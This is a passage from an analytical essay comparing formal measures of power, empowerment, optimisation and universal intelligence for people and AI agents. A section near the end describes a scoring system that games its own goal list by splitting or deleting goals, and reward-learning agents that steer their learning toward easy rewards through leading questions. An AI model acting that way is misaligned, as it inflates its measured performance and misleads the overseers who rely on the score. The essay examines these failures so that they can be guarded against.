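Independence is easy to accept for unrelated goals. If a person could learn Spanish equally well in two cities, her chances of learning it shouldn't affect which city gives her more power. Independence is less convincing for things that are useful only in combination.

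Suppose one shop sells left-hand gloves and another sells hats. If right-hand gloves are unavailable, the hat shop is more useful. If everyone can easily get a right-hand glove, the glove shop may be better, because its customers can have a pair. The capability for "owning a right-hand glove" is the same with either shop, yet it affects which shop is better, which I3 forbids.

If "owning a pair of gloves" is counted as a goal of its own, the two situations also differ in the capability for that goal, and I3 no longer applies to the comparison in the same way. But by neutrality, this goal counts no more than any other. If the family also contains "owning a hat and a right-hand glove", adding right-hand gloves raises the hat shop's score as much as the glove shop's, and the two tie again. The score can reflect that gloves belong together only if whoever compiles the family includes the useful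 combination and leaves out the useless one.

Overlapping goals cause the opposite problem. Anyone who can get to Paris can also get to France, so a family that contains both goals counts one ability twice. A family with separate goals for travelling on the red bus and on the blue bus does the same, as in the objection to counting options. The sum has no term for similarity between goals, so the only way to correct for overlap is to choose the goal family differently.

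### Reliability against breadth

Heitzig and Potham base reliability preference on their judgement that a choice like the one at A gives more power than a choice like the one at B. Many people will agree, but it is hard to say why. Suppose a hundred people visit each station, with 25 wanting each of the four outcomes. At A, the 50 who want *w* or *x* all succeed and the other 50 all fail. At B, everyone has an even chance, so on average 50 succeed there too.

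One possible reason for an exponent above 1 is that people can plan around dependable options. Someone who can rely on the bus can arrange to meet a friend across town. However, meeting a friend across town can itself be a goal in the family, and an unreliable bus already lowers the capability for that goal. An exponent above 1 then penalises the same unreliability a second time.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) gave a different reason, which was to encourage a robot to reduce uncertainty. That may justify designing a robot's objective this way, but it doesn't show that a visitor to A is more able to get what she wants than a visitor to B.

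The ordinary Pigou–Dalton principle gives the opposite ranking, with B above A. Heitzig and Potham apply that principle when they combine the power of different people. They favour equality between people but inequality between one person's possible goals.

When chance comes before choice, an exponent above 1 can have the odd effect of making a person's power certain to rise even though she receives nothing. Suppose a coin toss will send her to one of two shops, one offering a choice between *w* and *x* and the other between *y* and *z*. Before the toss, her capability for each outcome is 0.5, so with an exponent of 2 her power is 0 bits. After the toss, it is 1 bit whichever shop she is in. With an exponent of 1, it is 1 bit both before and after.

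### How much rests on the simplest formula

I5 is about capabilities, and it becomes a preference for high probabilities only because Heitzig and Potham chose to define capability as a discounted probability. Their axioms allow other definitions, such as

C(*s*) = γ × √(average of C(*s*′)<sup>2</sup>).

This formula meets all six axioms for single goals. Ignoring the discount, it makes capability the square root of the probability of success, so a 50% chance of success gives a capability of 0.71. Combining the goals with an exponent of 2 then cancels the square root and leaves the plain probability. A and B are tied again at 1 bit, and D leads with 1.49 bits.

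If the evaluator instead uses fourth powers and a fourth root, an even chance counts as 0.84, and with an exponent of 2 the sum is 2.83 at B and 2 at A. B then has more power than A, even though the score still satisfies reliability preference as I5 states it. The axioms alone therefore don't determine the comparison that motivated them. The evaluator could fix this by applying I5 directly to probabilities, but would then be assuming that A ranks above B instead of deriving it.

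The simplest formula also has a practical advantage, which is a good reason to prefer it: a discounted probability has a meaning that people can check against records of what happens, whereas the fourth root of a probability does not. For the same reason, anyone who reports individual power should also report the plain chances of success, since the exponent and the definition of capability can each undo the other's effect.

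### The model of the person

Individual power depends on what a person would do if she had each goal, including goals she has never had. Heitzig and Potham sketch a model in which people act partly from habits that reflect social norms and partly by imperfect calculation. They may also be wrong about how others will behave. When a person calculates, the probability of each action is proportional to e<sup>β*Q*</sup>, where *Q* is how good she thinks the action is for her goal and β is her degree of rationality. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the action she thinks is best.

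Suppose each of *k* buttons always produces a different outcome, and a person without habits knows which button does what. For each outcome, the right button has a *Q* of 1 and the others have a *Q* of 0, so her capability for that outcome is e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + *k* − 1). The table shows her individual power with an exponent of 2.

| Buttons | Empowerment (bits) | Power with β = 3 (bits) | Power with β = 2 (bits) |
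|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.02 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1.51 | −1.05 |

With β = 3, the score is highest at 19 buttons, and 100 buttons score lower than four because the extra outcomes don't make up for the extra mistakes. In general, the score peaks at (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1) buttons. With β = 2, the peak is at about six, so a panel of four scores higher than one of 19. An evaluator who misjudges the person's rationality may therefore rank the two panels in the wrong order. The peak also depends on the exponent ζ. With ζ = 1, adding buttons always raises the score, although by less and less.

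A person's power depends on what she knows as well as how well she chooses. In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and binds itself to obey them, a fully rational person gets whichever task she wants, and her power is 1 bit. If it obeys the buttons without labelling them, she has to guess, and her power with an exponent of 2 is −1 bit. That is lower than her power of 0 when the robot ignores the buttons and always does task A. Empowerment is 1 bit whenever the buttons work, whether or not they are labelled.

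In that paper, Heitzig and Potham also assumed that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They state that they chose this assumption for the incentives it gives the robot, not because it is realistic. The assumption may suit a machine's objective, but it makes the score less reliable as a measurement. To find out what people can achieve, an evaluator needs the most accurate model of their behaviour available. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note about their own results, conclusions drawn from a model apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

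The evaluator can test how much the model affects the score by calculating it twice, once with the model and once assuming a person who always chooses best. For the visitor to A who hits the intended button nine times in ten, the score with an exponent of 2 is 0.70 bits with the model and 1 bit with perfect choices. The 0.30-bit difference comes entirely from her slips.

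## Which goals to count, and how to weight them

Every score that averages or adds up successes needs a list of goals, and changing the list can reverse a ranking even when the world and the person stay the same. The table gives the average best chance of success at the four stations for goals of different breadth. A narrow goal accepts only one outcome, while broader goals accept either of two, such as "*w* or *y*", or any of three, such as "anything except *z*".

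| Station | One outcome (4 goals) | Either of two (6 goals) | Any of three (4 goals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

D ranks first for the narrowest goals, A ranks first for goals that accept two outcomes, and A and B tie for first for the broadest goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their results similarly depend on the goal family, and that they did not consider goals outside it.

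### What luck achieves

A person's actions at C make no difference, so C's row shows how often luck alone satisfies each kind of goal. Luck satisfies goals that specify just one of the four outcomes one time in four.

Suppose there are *N* goals, and every course of events satisfies exactly one of them. Take any behaviour that is the same whatever the goal, and let *q*(*g*) be the probability that it leads to goal *g*. Since exactly one goal always comes true, these probabilities add up to 1. The agent ignores its goal, so *q*(*g*) is also its chance of success when its goal happens to be *g*. Its average success over all the goals is therefore

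(1/*N*) × Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *q*(*g*) = 1/*N*.

This holds however sophisticated the behaviour is. A person at D who always presses the button for *w* succeeds with probability 0.7 if she wants *w* and 0.1 if she wants anything else, which averages 0.25, the same as pressing at random. To do better, she has to press different buttons for different goals. That isn't enough on its own, because a person at A who confuses the two buttons acts differently for *w* and *x* but never gets either.

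The rule also gives individual power a natural zero. If the goals are mutually exclusive and exhaustive and there is no discounting, a person who ignores her goal scores 0 bits with an exponent of 1, and 0 or less with a higher exponent. A positive score therefore means her behaviour depends on her goal.

When goals overlap, a person is more likely to succeed by luck. If a course of events satisfies *K* of the *N* goals on average, a person who ignores her goal succeeds with probability *K*/*N*. Each outcome at the stations satisfies three of the six goals that accept two outcomes, so C scores 0.5 on them. The passenger locked in a train that stops at eight towns satisfies all eight goals, so she always succeeds by luck alone.

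Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing the two rates in the records of a system that people already use. Suppose users of an assistant achieve the goal they are pursuing in 60% of sessions, and an average session satisfies 3 of the 20 goals on the list, intended or not. Luck alone would then produce a success rate of only 15%. The comparison requires a record of which goal each user was pursuing.

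### Goals stated atom by atom

A sceptic can use the rule to argue against the idea of a general capacity to achieve goals. A fully specified goal would give the position of every atom in the universe. Agents can achieve almost none of these goals, so a brilliant planner, a monkey and a random number generator have practically the same average success across all of them. On this view, an agent looks generally capable only because we test it on the tiny fraction of goals we care about.

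A smaller example helps test the objection. There are 100 coins on a table. A person can set ten of them as she likes, and a machine keeps tossing the other 90. If every complete arrangement is a goal, there are 2<sup>100</sup> goals, and her best chance of achieving any one of them is 2<sup>−90</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>−28</sup>. Someone who sets the ten coins at random has a chance of 2<sup>−100</sup>. Both chances are practically zero, but the first is 1,024 times the second.

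Adding up the chances instead of averaging them shows this difference. With an exponent of 1, individual power is log<sub>2</sub>(2<sup>100</sup> × 2<sup>−90</sup>) = 10 bits for the first person and 0 for the second. The first person would also score 10 bits if the list contained only the arrangements of her own ten coins, so the ninety coins she can't control don't lower her score. The station's empowerment is also 10 bits on either list. An exponent of 2 works much worse because it squares each tiny chance, which lowers the first person's score to −80 bits even though she still controls the same ten coins.

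Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that human goals are few and coarse compared with the worlds in which people pursue them. We care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. If we count every possible arrangement of particles as a goal, we therefore give a person credit for controlling things that nobody cares about.

### A bus ticket or ten seats

Much smaller changes in description can also change a score. Suppose that *w* at station A is a train ticket and *x* is a ticket for a bus with ten seats. If an evaluator starts recording the seat number, *x* becomes ten finer outcomes. The table shows the results if the machine assigns seats at random and if the passenger picks her own. POWER again uses an independent, uniformly distributed reward for each outcome.

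| Score | Seats not recorded | Recorded, chance picks | Recorded, passenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 3.46 |
| Individual power, exponent 1 (bits) | 1 | 1 | 3.46 |
| Individual power, exponent 2 (bits) | 1 | 0.14 | 3.46 |
| POWER | 0.667 | 0.629 | 0.917 |

If the seat is assigned at random, the passenger's capability for each of the ten seats is 0.1. Its square is 0.01, so the ten seats add 0.1 to the sum, instead of the 1 that the bus ticket added before. The total is 1.1, and its logarithm is 0.14. With more seats, the bus would contribute less, and the score would approach that of C, where the only sure outcome is *w*. Yet the passenger can still choose between the train and the bus as reliably as before. Empowerment stays at 1 bit because the random seat number gives no further information about which button she pressed.

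If the passenger picks her seat, she can bring about any of eleven outcomes with certainty, which gives log<sub>2</sub> 11 = 3.46 bits. Some increase is reasonable if people care where they sit. If nobody does, the extra 2.46 bits come only from the evaluator's decision to record seat numbers. The same problem arises with any other near-duplicate options.

Heitzig and Potham warn that a goal family can distort the score because some goals come in many more variations than others, or are much broader. They had already advised against using single states as goals in their 2025 paper, partly because such a family works poorly when someone refines the world model.

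Keeping the broad goal on the list next to the finer ones partly solves this problem. If "a bus ticket for any seat" remains a goal, individual power with an exponent of 2 is 1.07 bits when the seat is assigned at random, close to the original 1 bit. But when the passenger chooses the seat, the score is 3.58 bits, slightly more inflated than without the broad goal.

### Goals that people generally have

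Another approach is to list only goals that people are likely to have. Heitzig and Potham propose deriving them from large language models, which are trained on human writing and so contain broad information about what people want. This requires statistics about people in general but no data about the particular person, and they expect it to reduce the risk of relying on a wrong model of that person's wishes.

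Such a list would probably contain "catch the bus" and leave out seat 7. But someone still has to decide how finely to divide the goals. People write about restaurants in far more detail than about sewers, so a list that follows the distinctions in their writing could include fifty goals about dinner and only one about working drains. The list would also omit rare wishes, which matters most to people with unusual needs. In discussing a rival approach based on freedoms, Heitzig and Potham note that it is difficult to compile a list of fundamental capabilities. Their proposal still requires a list of goals, although it avoids ranking some as more fundamental than others.

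Their only formal requirement for the list is coverage, meaning that every state belongs to at least one goal. They call it a very weak form of neutrality about goals, and their derivation of the formula relies on it. Coverage doesn't constrain the list's level of detail. The list with one bus ticket and the list with ten seats can both satisfy it, and so can a list whose only goal is "anything at all", on which everyone always scores 0 bits.

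### Making every state a goal

Heitzig and Potham also describe a way to do without a separate list, by treating every state in the model as a goal. In a world shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, individual power then follows the formula

2<sup>I(*s*)</sup> = 1 + γ<sup>ζ</sup> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *p*(*s*′)<sup>ζ</sup> 2<sup>I(*s*′)</sup>,

where *s*′ runs over the possible next states and *p*(*s*′) is the probability of reaching *s*′ if the person tries to. The 1 stands for the present state, which she has already attained. The rest follows because her chance of reaching a distant state is the product of her chances at each step along the way. A computer can start from the final states and work backwards, without going through the goals one at a time. If several paths can lead to the same state, Heitzig and Potham keep the formula but reinterpret each goal as a particular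 course of events from the present up to some later point.

Nobody can now tamper with the list without changing the model, but the details of the model matter more. In the example of the bus with randomly assigned seats, suppose the exponent is 2 and there is no discounting. If the passenger first gets a ticket and later learns her seat, the sum is 1 for the station, 1 for the train and 1.1 for the bus and its seats. Her score is log<sub>2</sub> 3.1 = 1.63 bits, compared with 1.58 if the model has no seats. Few passengers would notice if the seat number were printed on the ticket instead, but this removes a step from the model, which lowers the sum to 2.1 and the score to 1.07 bits.

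Under this formula, an agent's score also increases just because time passes. The passenger locked in the train goes through eight further states whatever she does, so her sum is 9 and her score is 3.17 bits. Extra stops would raise her score further.

### Weighting the goals

An evaluator can give fine-grained goals less weight instead of removing them, but simply dividing the bus ticket's weight among the seats does not work. With a weight of 1 for the train and 0.1 for each seat, individual power with an exponent of 2 is 1 bit if the passenger picks her seat, which is the right value when nobody cares about seats. If the seat is assigned at random, power drops to 0.01 bits, even lower than without weights.

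A better method is to keep the broad goal and give it most of the weight. If "a bus ticket for any seat" has a weight of 0.9 and each specific seat has 0.01, the score is 0.93 bits when the seat is assigned at random and 1 bit when the passenger chooses it. Giving simpler goals more weight tends to have this effect, because a broad goal usually has a shorter description than its finer variants. Some measures of an agent's skill use universal simplicity weights, which extend the idea to every goal that a computer program can specify.

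Simple goals are not always the ones that matter, though. A very short program can check whether exactly seven coins show heads, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a friend has forgiven you. Weighting goals by simplicity is easiest to defend when choosing between levels of detail, as with the bus and its seats, but it is a poor guide to the relative importance of unrelated goals.

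A designer could also let the weights depend on the particular person. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that starts out ignorant of her goals and updates its beliefs as it observes her. The score would then be an average over goals, weighted by how probable the robot currently considers each one, instead of a plain sum. The designer could adjust how fast the robot learns and forgets to get anything between a system that only preserves people's options and an ordinary assistant that serves the wishes it has inferred.

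As the robot learns what a person wants, the score becomes a worse measure of her capacity. Suppose the robot is 97% sure that she wants *w* and gives each of the other three outcomes a probability of 1%. Her average chance of success is then 0.98 at A, 0.97 at C and 0.7 at D. Moving her from A to C lowers this average by only 0.01, although it takes away her only real choice. The once-in-*N* rule also stops applying, because with these weights a person at A who always presses the button for *w*, whatever she wants, averages 0.97. Learned weights suit an assistant choosing today's lunch, but they are much riskier for an irreversible decision, because the person may later want something else.

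### Comparing situations for every goal at once

Weights are unnecessary when one situation is at least as good as another for every goal. Oberman uses such comparisons to study how an AI adviser could erode a person's power. His results therefore don't depend on a distribution over reward functions, which Thorstad and Tarsney had criticised.

For each policy a person could follow, he records how she would divide her time among the possible states and actions, with later time counting for less. Together, these divisions form the set of futures she can bring about. One situation gives her at least as much power as another if its set contains the other's. This holds exactly when her best achievable result is at least as good under every utility function, meaning every way of assigning values to states and actions. The ranking is only partial, so some situations cannot be ranked against each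 other. In Oberman's example, a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor one who can go anywhere can each do things that the other cannot.

As with these two people, every pair of stations except A and C has one goal that favours the first station and another that favours the second. The numbers in brackets are the best chances of success at the two stations, in order.

| Pair | A goal that favours the first | A goal that favours the second |
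|---|---|---|
| A and B | *w* (1, 0.5) | *y* or *z* (0, 1) |
| A and C | *x* (1, 0) | none |
| A and D | *w* (1, 0.7) | *y* (0, 0.7) |
| B and C | *y* (0.5, 0) | *w* (0.5, 1) |
| B and D | *w* or *x* (1, 0.8) | *w* (0.5, 0.7) |
| C and D | *w* (1, 0.7) | *x* (0, 0.7) |

C ranks below A because a person at A can do everything that a person at C can, and can also get *x*. Even this ranking depends on how the options are described. If the train tickets at A are for aisle seats and those at C are for window seats, a traveller who wants a window is better off at C, so no pair is ranked once the model records seats. Adding detail to a model can remove rankings but never create them, because the comparison must hold for everyone, including people who ignore the detail. A comparison over every goal therefore still uses a particular goal family, which consists of the goals that can be expressed using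 the model's distinctions.

Some important questions can be answered with the partial order alone. Oberman considers the value a person can guarantee herself whatever the adviser tells her. He proves that following its advice more often never raises this value under any utility function. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything she might have done anyway, and that her choices when she doesn't follow the advice are independent of it. In his simplest example, she chooses each day between a hard task that she values and an easy one that she doesn't. If she follows the adviser 30% of the time, she can guarantee herself only 70% of the value she could get alone.

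To rank the remaining pairs, an evaluator needs a numerical measure, which requires a further input, such as one utility function or a distribution over many. Oberman treats POWER and empowerment as two such measures. They can rank A and D differently, but both are always consistent with the partial order. Individual power is also consistent with it if the person always chooses the best action. If the measure accounts for her mistakes, it may violate the partial order, because a panel of 100 buttons can then score lower than a panel with only 19 of them.

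Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power between a person and an adviser:

- It must not depend on a distribution over reward functions.
- It must measure the ability to make outcomes different, and not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
- It must give the adviser zero power if its messages have no effect, and as much power as an agent acting directly if the person always obeys.
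- It must yield a number for what the person has lost, compared with what she could originally attain.

According to Oberman, POWER fails the first two conditions. Empowerment meets them but fails the fourth, because a loss of 2 bits doesn't show how much less a person can get of what she wants. The partial order alone can't give a number for the loss. Oberman calls Heitzig and Potham's score the closest recent construction to his own but doesn't test it against the list. Individual power needs no distribution over reward functions, but its goal family and equal weights serve much the same purpose. It also has trouble with the second condition when goals overlap, as the locked passenger's 3 bits show.

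His own tie-breaker is the utility function the person had before she met the adviser. This standard is sensible for judging whether a particular person has lost out, provided someone knows what she wanted. It doesn't help parents saving for a newborn, because they don't yet know what the child will want.

### When a system can change its own goal family

The choice of goals becomes a safety problem if a system can influence the list used to score it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot told to maximise people's capability to attain goals can game the choice of goal family. For example, a ticketing system might earn credit for its customers' individual power and also maintain the list of goals. If customers could already pick their seats, the system can raise the score at A from 1 bit to 3.46 bits by listing each seat as a separate goal, without improving the service. If its credit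 depends on the average chance of success instead, it can raise A's score from 0.5 to 1 by deleting the unreachable goals *y* and *z*, though such deletions don't affect individual power.

The list of goals can be distorted even if the system isn't scheming. Heitzig and Potham identify several places where errors could enter, including training the world model, deciding how detailed it should be and choosing the possible goals. Each could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate picture that makes people look more powerful than they are. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testers to attack the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

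Weights that a system learns are open to a subtler kind of manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Such an agent may push the learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. For example, a canteen robot that cooks only soup well could ask its customers leading questions until it is confident that they all want soup. An agent may also refuse to learn, or choose an action that is worse than some alternative under every reward function it considers possible.

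Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent an agent from steering its learning process towards a reward function that is easier to optimise. A process is unriggable if the agent cannot steer it in this way. It is uninfluenceable if it works by discovering facts about the environment, such as what the customers ordered before the robot arrived. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

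This is harder to apply to people, because their wishes change in response to what they are offered. After a year of good soup, the customers may really prefer it, which makes their old orders out of date. Oberman leaves such changes to future work. An evaluator can at least fix the list of goals and their weights before the system starts, which prevents both of the ticketing system's tricks. This protection is lost if every state in the model counts as a goal and the system maintains the model, because the system can then add goals by describing the world in more detail.

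## Scoring the agent's skill rather than its situation

Most of the scores so far measure what an agent's position in the world allows it to achieve. POWER assumes perfect skill, and individual power combines a person's mistakes and opportunities into one total. Someone choosing between two robots for the same warehouse, or wondering whether a chess program is more intelligent than a crow, needs to know how well each agent uses its position.

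### Bits of optimisation for one known goal

The easiest case is an agent whose goal is known. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and then finding how rare an equally good result would be without any effort:

optimisation = log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ default probability of an outcome at least this good).

If eight outcomes are equally likely by default and an agent gets the second best, the default probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, so the agent scores 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. When chance affects the outcome, the score is an average over the possible outcomes.

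The table applies this to a person who wants *w* and considers the other three outcomes equally bad. The default is to press buttons at random.

| Station | Chance of *w* by default | Chance of *w* with the best button | Average bits, best button | Average bits, random pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

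C scores 0, which is right, because nobody deserves credit for getting *w* there. But pressing at random earns half a bit at the other stations, even though it is no better than the default, because a lucky hit adds bits and a miss subtracts none. Someone who always finds the best button scores 0, 1 or 1.4 bits depending on where she stands, so her situation still affects the result. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such scores, imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first would earn far more bits, though it is no harder.

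The number of attempts doesn't affect the score either. A program that finds a one-in-a-million design by testing a million designs gets the same 20 bits as one that finds it on its first try.

Yudkowsky also suggested scoring plans instead of outcomes, by how rare it is for a plan to have such a high expected value. At D, one of the four buttons is best for getting *w*, so choosing it scores 2 bits whether or not it works this time. This removes luck from the score, but makes the score depend on which plans are listed. If someone adds 96 dead buttons to the panel at D, choosing the right one scores 6.6 bits, even if a clear label makes it as easy to find as before.

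### Six conditions that leave only expected utility

Ranking outcomes ignores how much better one is than another. To include this, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, start from a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number such that the agent prefers gambles with a higher average. They compare the probabilities of the outcomes by default with the probabilities after the agent acts, and list six formal conditions for a score:

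- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Indifference to scaling: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Indifference to shifting: adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
- Zero for no gain: the score is 0 if expected utility is the same as by default.
- Strict monotonicity: higher expected utility always means a higher score.
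- Linearity in mixtures: if an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score is the average of the scores for the two.

The conditions include two kinds of indifference because a utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. A seventh, informal condition is that the score should be "interesting and not weird".

The six formal conditions conflict only if the score must also cover an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, even though the post's full title announces an impossibility. Suppose an agent's action raises its expected utility, and we shrink all its utilities towards 0 by multiplying them by ever smaller positive numbers. Indifference to scaling keeps the score at the same positive value. But the utilities approach those of an indifferent agent, whose score must be 0 because it can't gain anything, and continuity rules out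 a jump from that positive value to 0.

If we leave out indifferent agents, the conditions can all hold, but only for scores of the form

(expected utility achieved − expected utility by default) ÷ *k*,

where *k* is a positive number that doubles when all utilities double. The proof is short. Linearity means that the score is an average of separate scores for the individual outcomes. By strict monotonicity, these separate scores must rank all gambles in the same order as the utilities do. Suppose a stranded traveller values staying put at 0, a bus at 3 and a train at 4. The bus is then worth exactly as much to her as a 75% chance of the train, so its score must lie three quarters of the way from the score for staying put to the score for the train. The separate scores are therefore the utilities themselves with a different zero and unit. The condition about zero gain fixes the zero, and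 only the unit *k* remains open.

So the conflict is between the six formal conditions and the informal one. A score that meets all six is the gain in expected utility expressed in another unit, not a new theory of optimisation. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel present this as moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting score of this kind, though a clever choice of *k* might still lead to one.

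Simple choices of *k* have drawbacks. Suppose the traveller's three outcomes are equally likely by default, which gives an expected utility of 2.33. If *k* is the gap between the best and worst utilities, securing the bus scores 0.67/4 = 0.17. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 to the list of outcomes lowers the score to 0.0007, even if the catastrophe cannot happen. Using the standard deviation of the default utilities as *k* avoids this and gives a score of 0.39, but it fails when the default outcome is certain, because the standard deviation is then 0.

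The alternatives each give up something else.

| Score | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's count of bits | Continuity, zero for no gain, strict monotonicity |
| The same count, weighted by utility above the worst outcome | The same three conditions, and it can change when an impossible outcome joins the list |
| Alex Altair's relative gain: the gain divided by the size of the default expected utility | Indifference to shifting |
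| John Wentworth's description length, in which each unit of expected utility is one bit | Indifference to scaling |
| Scott Garrabrant's least disturbance | Linearity in mixtures |

The traveller's case shows how Yudkowsky's count violates strict monotonicity. Taking the bus scores log<sub>2</sub>(3/2) = 0.58 bits and taking the train scores log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58. A coin toss between the train and staying put therefore averages 0.79 bits, more than the bus, even though its expected utility is 2 and the bus's is 3. Altair's score counts a rise in utility from 2 to 3 as a 50% gain, but adding 100 to every utility reduces that gain to 1%.

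Garrabrant's score is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce a result at least as good. It measures the change from default probabilities *p* to new ones *q* by Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/*q*). If the default chance of success is 50%, raising it to 70% scores 0.13 bits, raising it to 90% scores 0.74, and making success certain scores infinity. The score is not linear. A coin toss between doing nothing and the 90% plan also gives a 70% chance of success, so it scores 0.13 bits, although the average of the two options' scores is 0.37. One can therefore no longer assign a number of bits to each outcome and average them to get the score.

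When expected utility falls, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the smallest change that would bring it back to the default level. The combined score is not strictly monotonic for losses, although they state that it is. Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 4 and 10, and the default is an even chance of 0 or 10. An agent that takes a guaranteed 4 scores −0.26 bits. An agent that takes a 70% chance of 0 and a 30% chance of 10 has a lower expected utility, 3, but scores −0.12 bits or better. A variant in one of their footnotes avoids this problem by measuring how far the default would have to change to produce a result at least as bad.

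### Universal intelligence

All these scores require a known goal and compare the agent only with a default in its own world. One can instead give every agent the same large set of tasks, so that no agent benefits from a better situation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took this idea as far as it goes. They surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and summarised them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

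Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π),

where π is the agent and μ runs over all environments that a computer program can describe. V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

Each environment includes its own goal, so the formula needs no separate list of goals. The environment sends the agent observations and a reward signal, and the agent has to discover what produces the reward. Its score therefore depends partly on how quickly it learns. Animal trainers use the same method, since they can't explain a task to a dog but can give it food for the right behaviour. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing count as different environments, so the sum covers goals as well as worlds.

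There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give each environment half the weight of one whose program is one bit shorter. An environment with a 20-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. With these weights, agents that reason this way do better on average. Such an agent can still be unlucky. In one of their examples, a man offers you $10 each time you say "yes" but will shoot you if you say it in the thirteenth round, so someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive.

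Legg and Hutter check that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment that the formula gives little weight. A basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. A program that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. For example, an agent at the foot of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting and none for climbing, but after climbing it can slide down for a large reward. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two steps, but an agent that considers only the next reward never deliberately climbs.

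AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires knowing what all the shorter programs do, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. Legg and Hutter accept this because they meant to provide a definition from which others could develop practical tests.

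### The choice of programming language

A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter consider this a minor problem because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length, so changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. But a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, which can be enough to change the agents' ranking.

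*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves how severe this can be, using an environment where one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and every other first action leads to no reward forever. In some languages, this environment has such a short program that it carries 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Whatever AIXI's first action is, some language makes it the wrong one, so the supposedly most intelligent agent scores close to 0 in that language.

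Conversely, any policy that a computer can carry out, even "do nothing", gets nearly the highest intelligence score in some language. In that language, the environment with the most weight stops all rewards as soon as an agent departs from the policy.

Leike and Hutter show that the problem largely remains even if we allow only languages with short translators to and from some ordinary language. A language that favours a policy to within one part in a thousand needs only 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but this description can also be short, as it is for "do nothing". Someone also has to choose the ordinary language first. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective. Like the other scores that average over many goals, it depends on weights that someone has to justify.

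### Testing agents on random programs

The proofs show what a bad choice of language can do, but a reasonable choice may still give useful results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) used a version of BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions, plus one they added that writes a random symbol. Their test generates programs at random and treats each as an environment. The chance of generating a program halves with each additional bit, so simple environments come up more often and no one has to calculate K. They discarded programs that ran for too long and ran each remaining one both normally and with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average.

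Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. After 100,000 steps per program, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, one that tracks only the average reward of each action, three standard learning programs, and a practical approximation of AIXI. The ranking depended on how much time the agents had to learn. In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower, and the approximation of AIXI no longer came first because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order.

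Changing the number of symbols or the order of the outputs made little difference. However, these were small changes to a single language, and Legg and Veness call their success with it one data point. They also could not understand many environments with programs of 30 symbols. The test measures skill at learning abstract symbol games, which may be only weakly related to skill in a kitchen or an office. Legg and Veness mention a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple learning program. That test used small worlds with random connections, and Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

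### Generality and capability

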